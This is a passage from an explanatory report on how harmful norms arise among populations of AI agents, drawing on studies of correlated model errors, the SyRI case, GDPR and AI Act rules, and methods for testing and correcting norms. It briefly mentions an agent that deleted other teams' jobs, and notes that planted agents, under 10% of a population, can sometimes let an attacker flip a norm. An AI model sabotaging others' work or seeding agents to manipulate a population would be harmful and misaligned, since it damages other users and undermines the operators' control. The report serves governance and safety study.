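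Agents can also agree without influencing one another, because they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if their errors were random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

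Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. This makes it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade less accurate ones, it overrated them because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

A second opinion is much less informative when it shares the first one's errors. Suppose 2% of applicants are committing fraud, and an agent flags 80% of them and 10% of honest applicants. An applicant with one flag has a 14% chance of being a fraudster. A second flag from an agent with independent errors raises this to 57%. If the second agent is a copy of the first and sees the same data, the chance is still 14%, although the file now shows two agents in agreement.

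Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each of the 20 firms used a different language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and one job description, the figure would be 75%, because every firm would pick the same quarter.

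An applicant whom every firm rejects may have been judged correctly, since firms with perfect judgement would also agree on whom to reject. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. When the firms shared a model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better on average, because the favoured ones could choose among several offers. That average leaves out the applicants whom nobody hired. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

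This advantage would probably not extend to welfare. A person who qualifies for housing benefit does not choose among competing offers of it, and refusing one claimant does not usually help another. The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives some reason to expect more overlap among newer ones.

Shared errors can create a ranking even if no agency makes more mistakes than before. Suppose five agencies each wrongly flag 10% of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, 59% of honest applicants have no flags and one in 100,000 is flagged by all five. If the agencies make identical errors, 90% have no flags and 10% are flagged by all five. An auditor who checked each agency separately would find the same error rate in both cases.

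This ranking comes from the agencies' choice of similar models, although no one designed it. It can arise without a cascade or a norm, and stopping the agents from communicating would not remove it. Darius and colleagues group this cause with emergent norms as "consensus", although either could operate without the other.

### How people's reactions can reinforce a flag

In the scenario, flagged applicants face more requests for documents, longer delays and home inspections. Some respond by applying less often or withholding information. An authority's agent may then treat the missing information as suspicious, or treat the fall in applications as a fall in need, which leads to smaller budgets. Each applicant responds reasonably, but together their responses make the assessments look correct.

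Darius and colleagues expect wealthier people to protect themselves better by keeping their agents separate from their personal data. People who depend on subsidised housing or school grants cannot do this as easily, because those programmes record information about them. The argument is plausible, but it remains a prediction. The Dutch government saw such reactions as something to prevent, and kept SyRI's risk model secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to it.

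### Can the person challenge the flag?

SyRI is stronger evidence for this step of the argument than for any other. The law required the government to announce each project in an official gazette, but not to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a report about them. They could ask to see the register of reports, but they first had to suspect they might be in it. The Hague District Court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a report.

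However, the government chose that secrecy, and it did not emerge from interaction. People also managed to challenge the system collectively when civil society groups brought the case and a trade union federation joined them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

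The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), applied this rule to scores that others rely on. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the details of the calculation, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

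Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody could give the person an explanation. The agency would not have made the decision, and the bank generally would not have the information needed to explain it. A flag that arrives without its context creates the same problem. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it, which helps people who do not know that a score exists.

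According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a second ruling on the same day bars private agencies from keeping records of a discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does. The German register keeps them for six months, but the agencies had been keeping them for three years.

The SCHUFA ruling concerns credit agencies and contracts, so a court would have to extend it to cover flags that public bodies exchange. The ruling's reasoning seems to allow this, but it would be harder to apply to a ranking built from many weak signals. Suppose an agent refuses any claim with 100 points or more, and five agencies' flags add 25 points each. The applicant has 125 points and would still be refused if any one flag were removed. Because no single flag is decisive, it may be that none of the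 five agencies owes an explanation, even though their flags together caused the refusal.

Article 22 would still cover the refusal itself if no human took part. The rule less clearly applies if an official approves nearly everything the agent recommends. The SyRI claimants argued that merely removing false positives was not meaningful human involvement, but The Hague District Court did not decide whether Article 22 applied. The court did find that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows, which supports treating a flag as more than a preparatory step.

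### The ban on social scoring

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring. The ban covers the sale and use of AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The Act's preamble allows lawful evaluations with a specific purpose.

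A ranking that nobody designed probably falls partly outside the ban. A housing authority could breach the ban by delaying someone's claim because of a flag that an agent based on their behaviour in an unrelated setting, even if nobody set out to build a scoring system. But if each authority makes a lawful and proportionate check for its own purpose, the ranking exists only in the combined results. No single organisation provides or operates it, so it is unclear whom a regulator could hold responsible.

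Other parts of the Act do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. A 2026 amendment postponed some duties and, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports, added restrictions on harmful uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and mainly bought time.

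The delay matters because the Act classes many systems for public benefits, credit scoring and hiring as high-risk. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main duties for these systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027. These duties should make individual flags more accurate and easier to challenge. But they apply to each system separately, so five agencies could all meet them and still make the same mistakes about the same people.

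## How a harmful norm can be found, prevented or changed

Tests of single agents miss many harmful norms because the harm appears only in the combined result, just as separate checks of five agencies miss the mistakes they share. Finding such a norm requires watching the whole population, and preventing or changing it requires altering the feedback that sustains it. That can mean changing what agents see of one another's choices, how readily they follow a majority, what they aim for, what stays in their records or who writes the rules. All of these changes have drawbacks, and some make coordination worse.

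### Testing whole populations

In a population test, researchers run many agents together several times and record which norm they settle on. That norm can depend on the starting point, so a test that used only balanced starts would have missed the second stable outcome that De Marzo and colleagues found among Gemma agents.

A test with too few runs can miss a harmful norm. If the norm forms in a share p of all runs, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no run produces the norm, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on how often the norm forms.

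| Runs without a harmful norm | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Published studies often have few runs, which puts them near the top of this table. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) ran three to five simulated societies per condition. An earlier study by Emergence AI ran one per model, and all ten agents in the Grok society died within four days. One run can prove that a failure is possible, but a few runs without a failure cannot show that it is rare.

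The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. Three starting points, three group sizes and four prompt wordings make 36 combinations, and testing each one 59 times would take 2,124 runs, so testers have to choose what to vary. Group size is worth varying because *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini's strategies for sharing a resource held up in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. The mixture of models is also worth varying, because a gradual upgrade can abruptly overturn a norm once enough agents have moved to the new model.

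*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* is the best guide to testing prompts. It covers 9,115 runs of 12 open-weight models, most of them small. Changes to the prompt's content altered the agents' behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes to the format alone did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those effects were large. Listing two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Another model formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's character in a sentence, and in none when it used a table. A tester with a small budget should vary the content first but still try a few changes of format.

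Someone also has to decide what to measure. The table shows the average amount that 20 booking agents would each get per meeting under four arrangements. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all agents get the same amount to nearly 1 when one agent gets everything. In the third arrangement, nobody reads one agent's messages, so it gets nothing and its partner takes the machine immediately.

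| Arrangement | Average payoff | Gini coefficient | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides who goes first | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Lower registration number goes first | 1.50 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Fair turns, but one agent is shut out | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| No norm, so agents claim at random | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The average is the same for the coin toss and the ranking. The Gini coefficient makes the group with an excluded agent look more equal than the group with the ranking, and makes the group without a norm look perfectly equal. An operator needs all three figures, and should calculate them for each owner as well as for each agent.

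An easier first check is to compare how the same agents behave alone and in a group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests measuring how often an agent criticises others' work in each setting. The paper also warns that such tendencies may shift when agents face real stakes and incomplete information, a limitation of all tests in simulation.

### Hiding what others chose

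If agents cannot see which options are popular, an option cannot gain support just because it is already popular. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) by adapting the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people in separate online markets downloaded unfamiliar songs. One at a time, agents running on 13 models picked four titles from a list of 48 computer-generated songs, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, agents in one "world" could not see the others' recommendations. In eight other worlds, they saw how many recommendations each song had, and in eight more, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

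Two random halves of the same population recommended almost the same songs when agents saw no counts, but separate worlds came to favour different songs when counts were shown. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. When the list was sorted, this was true of all 13. In the original experiment, people's choices moved back towards the songs with independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, but the LLM populations showed no reliable correction.

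Two milder measures also helped. In 12 of the 13 models, agents' choices diverged less from the ones they made independently when the list showed counts but wasn't sorted by them. The divergence was smaller again when agents examined 12 songs instead of four. More capable models followed the counts less, although De Marzo and colleagues expect conformity to grow as models improve. Different tasks may explain the conflict, because agents in the song experiment had lyrics to judge, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only a list of names and opinions.

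Hiding the counts did not harm Hashemi and colleagues' agents, because they gained nothing by agreeing, but it would do a lot of harm to agents that need to match. If booking agents are evenly split over which of two message formats they prefer, and none can see what the others use, half of their meetings fail. Hiding counts therefore suits judgements, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, much better than conventions.

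Agents choosing a convention can vote privately and see the total only afterwards. Suppose format A is slightly better than the alternative, and each of 101 agents independently has a 55% chance of preferring it. If everyone copies the first agent to choose, A wins 55% of the time. If they all vote privately and then adopt the winner, A wins about 84% of the time. However, somebody has to organise the vote, and voting does not correct a bias that most of the agents share.

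Agents also coordinate on cues that nobody meant to give them, such as the order of a list. Shuffling the list for each agent removes the advantage of whatever comes first, but it slows agreement. In the benchmarking study, agents on seven of eight models took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree on a name when each saw the names in a different order. Agents on the eighth model no longer agreed reliably.

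### Making agents harder to sway

Other methods leave the majority visible and tell agents to resist it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested six of these methods on 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after being told that several other models all disagreed with it. When the other models were wrong, models gave up 23% of their correct answers on general multiple-choice questions and 71% on short factual questions.

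Instructions that helped models keep correct answers also made them reject valid corrections. On the general questions, the strongest published method saved 7.9 more of every hundred correct answers that a wrong group challenged, but lost 15.3 of every hundred corrections that a correct group offered. It therefore increases the number of correct answers overall only if an agent is right and its peers wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse.

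Asking models to reason before answering was the one exception, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. There, models kept 7.2 more correct answers per hundred and made 9.6 more corrections. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to the derivation, which gives the model evidence that does not come from the group. No such evidence exists for an arbitrary norm.

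Mixing models has a similar limit, because adding another model helps most if it is right where the others are wrong, and models often make the same mistakes. One dissenter with the right answer lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on the general questions and 16 on the factual ones, but a dissenter with a second wrong answer made no clear difference. Hashemi and colleagues used only one model per population, so the debates among three different models in Okawa's study are more direct evidence that mixing can weaken a consensus.

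*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) recommends that agents treat one another's answers as claims to check instead of votes, and that any extra weight given to an agent depend on its record, not on a label such as "expert". The paper reports that wrong groups mislead models more easily than right groups correct them. Hussain and Nielbo's figures suggest the opposite, with right groups correcting 60% of wrong answers to the general questions. The advice is sensible in either case, but checking takes time and isn't possible for every claim.

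Agents can also keep their doubts to themselves. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) argues that discussion beats simple voting in some studies and not in others because of differences in how accurate agents are alone and how often they withhold disagreement. Having agents write down their answers before a discussion would at least record the disagreement.

### Fairness as one of the agents' aims

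Agents that ignore majorities can still settle on a rule that treats some of them badly. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) tried to prevent this in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* by changing how agents are rewarded. Their method, RAWL·E, uses the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours whatever does most for the worst-off. An agent gained 0.4 points when its action improved the position of the worst-off agent, and lost 0.4 when it could have done so but did not.

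Four agents gathered berries on a grid and could eat them or throw them to one another. In one scenario, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments grew more berries than others. The researchers ran each scenario 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps, and compared RAWL·E agents with ordinary learning agents. Both kinds received a reward for throwing a berry. "Well-being" is an estimate of how long an agent could live on its health and the berries it carried. The table gives the averages for the allotment scenario.

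| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini coefficient) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E agents more often developed norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was not. The worst-off agents gained and the group did not lose, although the difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant and the difference in survival was tiny. The pattern was the same in the other scenario, but the differences were smaller.

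Concern for the worst-off may not explain all of this. To keep total rewards comparable, Woodgate and colleagues gave RAWL·E agents 0.8 points for eating a berry and ordinary agents 1 point, but gave both 0.5 points for throwing one. Throwing was therefore relatively more attractive to RAWL·E agents even without the maximin reward. A third group with the lower reward for eating but no maximin reward would have separated the two causes.

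The method may also work less well in a large population. With only four agents, most often have a chance to help the worst-off one. Among a thousand, few actions would reach the worst-off agent, and helping the second worst-off would earn no reward. Agents also need to know how well the others are doing, which gives each a reason to exaggerate its needs.

In later work with LLM agents by Gupta and colleagues, altruistic groups sometimes starved even though the lake was healthy. The researchers also ran simple agents without language models. Among these, altruists did best when fish were scarce, while a mixture of altruistic and selfish agents did best when fish were plentiful. The mixture had no consistent advantage among LLM agents, which the researchers attribute to LLM agents staying closer to the norm they started with. RAWL·E agents learned from what happened to the worst-off, but an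 agent can't learn from a belief such as "preserve the lake" whether anyone is hungry.

### Taking turns and drawing lots

A rule can also share out the advantage even if agents don't care about one another. Turn-taking and coin tosses give booking agents the same average payoff, but turn-taking spreads the waiting more evenly. Over 20 meetings, each agent waits ten times with turn-taking, while with coin tosses about one agent in 50 waits at least 15 times.

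Turn-taking breaks down when two agents' records disagree, which the institute could prevent by keeping one shared log. A lottery needs no record of past turns, only a result that both agents can see and neither can influence. It also removes the advantage of a fast connection if the institute collects requests for an hour before each draw. But a lottery among agents favors teams that register more of them. If ten teams have one agent each, every team wins a tenth of the draws. If one team registered nine extra agents, it would win 10 out of 19, so the lottery should be among teams.

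Neither method accounts for urgency or how long someone has already waited. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), simulated cars at a crossing first learned which direction had priority. The researchers then gave them a form of guilt, a penalty for going first when the other car had been delayed much longer. The longest delay stayed at six time steps, but the number of cars delayed that long fell from 650 to 425, and total delay also fell slightly.

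The cars had access to one another's delays and could not misreport them. Booking agents that reported their own waiting times would have a reason to inflate them, so the institute would have to take the times from its own log.

### Changing a norm that already exists

Old records keep old norms in place, and an operator can let those records expire. The booking agent with 100 remembered meetings needed 36 contrary ones to change its behaviour. If it kept only its last 20, 18 of them with a claim, it would need at most seven. The score that RAWL·E agents give a behaviour similarly shrinks with age. But shorter memories also make good norms easier to overturn, and they would clear the record of an agent that once deleted other teams' jobs. Operators should therefore keep records of sabotage longer than records of lateness.

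An appeal corrects a single record, and it works only if the correction replaces the entry that agents read, which did not happen in the AI Village. Appeals also take time to review, though fewer mistakes should reach a reviewer if reporters lose influence for false reports, as in the system Ye and Steinhardt tested.

Agents could also take part in changing the rule itself. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, build on two of Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources: that people affected by rules should help to make them, and that rules should fit local needs. Their proposal works in five steps:

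1. An agent that finds a rule harmful or pointless sends a request with its reasons.
2. A specialised agent, called a synthesizer, drafts a new rule.
3. Other synthesizers discuss the draft and vote on it.
4. A final authority, which may include a human, approves or rejects it.
5. The synthesizers tell the other agents, which decide whether to follow the rule.

If many agents break the new rule, the system reconsiders it. This proposal comes from a position paper that reports no experiment. The nearest test with LLM agents is Gupta and colleagues' fishing simulation, where groups that voted on their rules but did not copy successful members lasted longest.

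Giving every agent a vote does not by itself protect a minority. If the 20 booking agents voted on replacing "lower registration number first" with a coin toss, ten would gain and ten would lose, so the vote would tie and the old rule would stay. A proposal to read the excluded agent's messages would get even less support, because the other 19 all do slightly better when that agent is excluded. Some protections, such as a minimum share of machine time for every team, therefore should not be subject to a vote.

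Temporary measures can move a population away from a norm that no agent wants to leave first. A booking agent that tries two-hour blocks alone loses 3 points. Suppose the institute compensated any two-hour agent whose job a one-hour agent cut off with slightly more than 3 points. Two-hour blocks would then be the better choice however few agents used them. Once everyone had switched, no job would be cut off, so the compensation would stop and the new norm would hold without it. An announcement would take even fewer resources, provided that each agent believed more than 60% of the others would follow it. Both measures help only if the institute is right about which norm is better.

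Planted agents that always follow the new norm can have the same effect once they reach the critical mass. The change lasts after they leave only if the new norm is stable without them. An attacker could use the same method, and De Marzo and colleagues calculate that fewer than 10% of agents can sometimes be enough. An operator could instead show new agents a record of fair behaviour, since Chen's agents showed almost no favouritism after reading a log of even splits. But if the record is invented, the agents rely on false information about their partners.

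### Softer signals than punishment

Punishment may not be a reliable way to replace a bad norm among LLM agents, because they often use it badly. In the benchmarking study, four agents could each contribute to a common pool and then pay to take points from one another. The option to punish raises contributions in experiments with people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment.

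In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) tested whether milder reactions work better. They simulated an epidemic among 100 learning agents that did not use language models and could stay at home or visit a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. The researchers supplied the norm that infected agents should stay out of public places. In one version, healthy agents could only force offenders into quarantine. In others, healthy agents forced quarantine about half as often and otherwise gave either an explicit warning or a hint, such as acting coldly. The table shows average results from 20 runs.

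| Version | Infected agents at home | Vaccinated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 61% | 82% | 41% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 37% | 20% |
| Quarantine and warnings | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 94% | 2% |

Hints improved isolation only slightly, because it was already above 90% in every version with reactions. The large difference in deaths probably comes from vaccination, a norm that nobody designed and that emerged only in the version with hints. Tzeng and colleagues do not isolate the reason. The ban on infected agents also covered the clinic, so fear of quarantine may have kept agents from getting vaccinated.

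In this simulation, a warning counted half as much as a real punishment, as a sign of what might follow. A hint counted 30% as much in the same way, but it also changed the agent's reward immediately, so it was not a weaker signal than a warning. The experiment therefore supports adding hints to punishment, but not the claim that gentler signals work better because they are gentle. All messages were honest, and every agent understood them. LLM agents find it hard to learn an arbitrary rule from coldness or silence, so a plain explanation may be the better soft signal for them.

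### Designed rules, emergent rules and mixtures

Designers can make bad rules too. The Dutch government chose SyRI's secrecy, and Borah gave the "kings" power that most of them used to ruin their own group. People can read a designed rule and hold its author responsible, but the author may know less than the agents do. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that an agent may recognise a problem long before an outside observer does.

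When traffic in the crossing simulation was equal, north–south cars gained priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in 492, so chance decided which direction had priority. When north–south traffic was 30% heavier, cars in the lighter flow learned to stop, which kept delays low. After the researchers reversed the traffic, the cars reversed the norm in about 6,000 time steps, compared with 25,000 to learn the first one. Average journeys were 19% shorter than with sensor-controlled traffic lights and 12% shorter than with an earlier hybrid system.

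These figures leave out the collisions that happened while the agents were learning, which dropped sharply only after about 20,000 steps. A traffic light would have prevented them from the start. Where mistakes are dangerous, a designer could let the norm form in a simulation and install it afterwards, but the norm would then adapt no better than any other fixed rule.

Central oversight is most useful when no agent has a reason to object to a norm. For example, sellers that keep prices high benefit from that norm, so only someone outside the group will act for the buyers. A central body can also compare results across organisations, which is the only way to notice that five agencies reject the same people. However, a mistake by the central body affects everyone under its oversight.

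Local variety limits that damage. Suppose a rule has a 20% chance of being harmful. If ten institutes share one rule, there is a 20% chance that all ten suffer. If each independently adopts its own, two suffer on average, which is the same expected harm, but at least one is almost certain to have a good rule that the others can copy. However, variety causes more mismatches for agents that work across several institutes. Large populations of agents on the same model also tend to settle on the same norm, so someone would have to arrange the variety, for example by giving the institutes different models or starting rules.

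A hybrid approach would impose only the rules that must hold everywhere and leave the rest to the agents. The institute could guarantee each team some machine time, require a reason for every refusal and keep the log, while the agents decided the length of blocks and the order of jobs. Requiring a person to approve rule changes adds accountability but slows adaptation, and it works only if that person understands what the rule does. Morris-Martin and colleagues warn that the human and the system may also disagree about the goals, which would require another procedure to decide between them.
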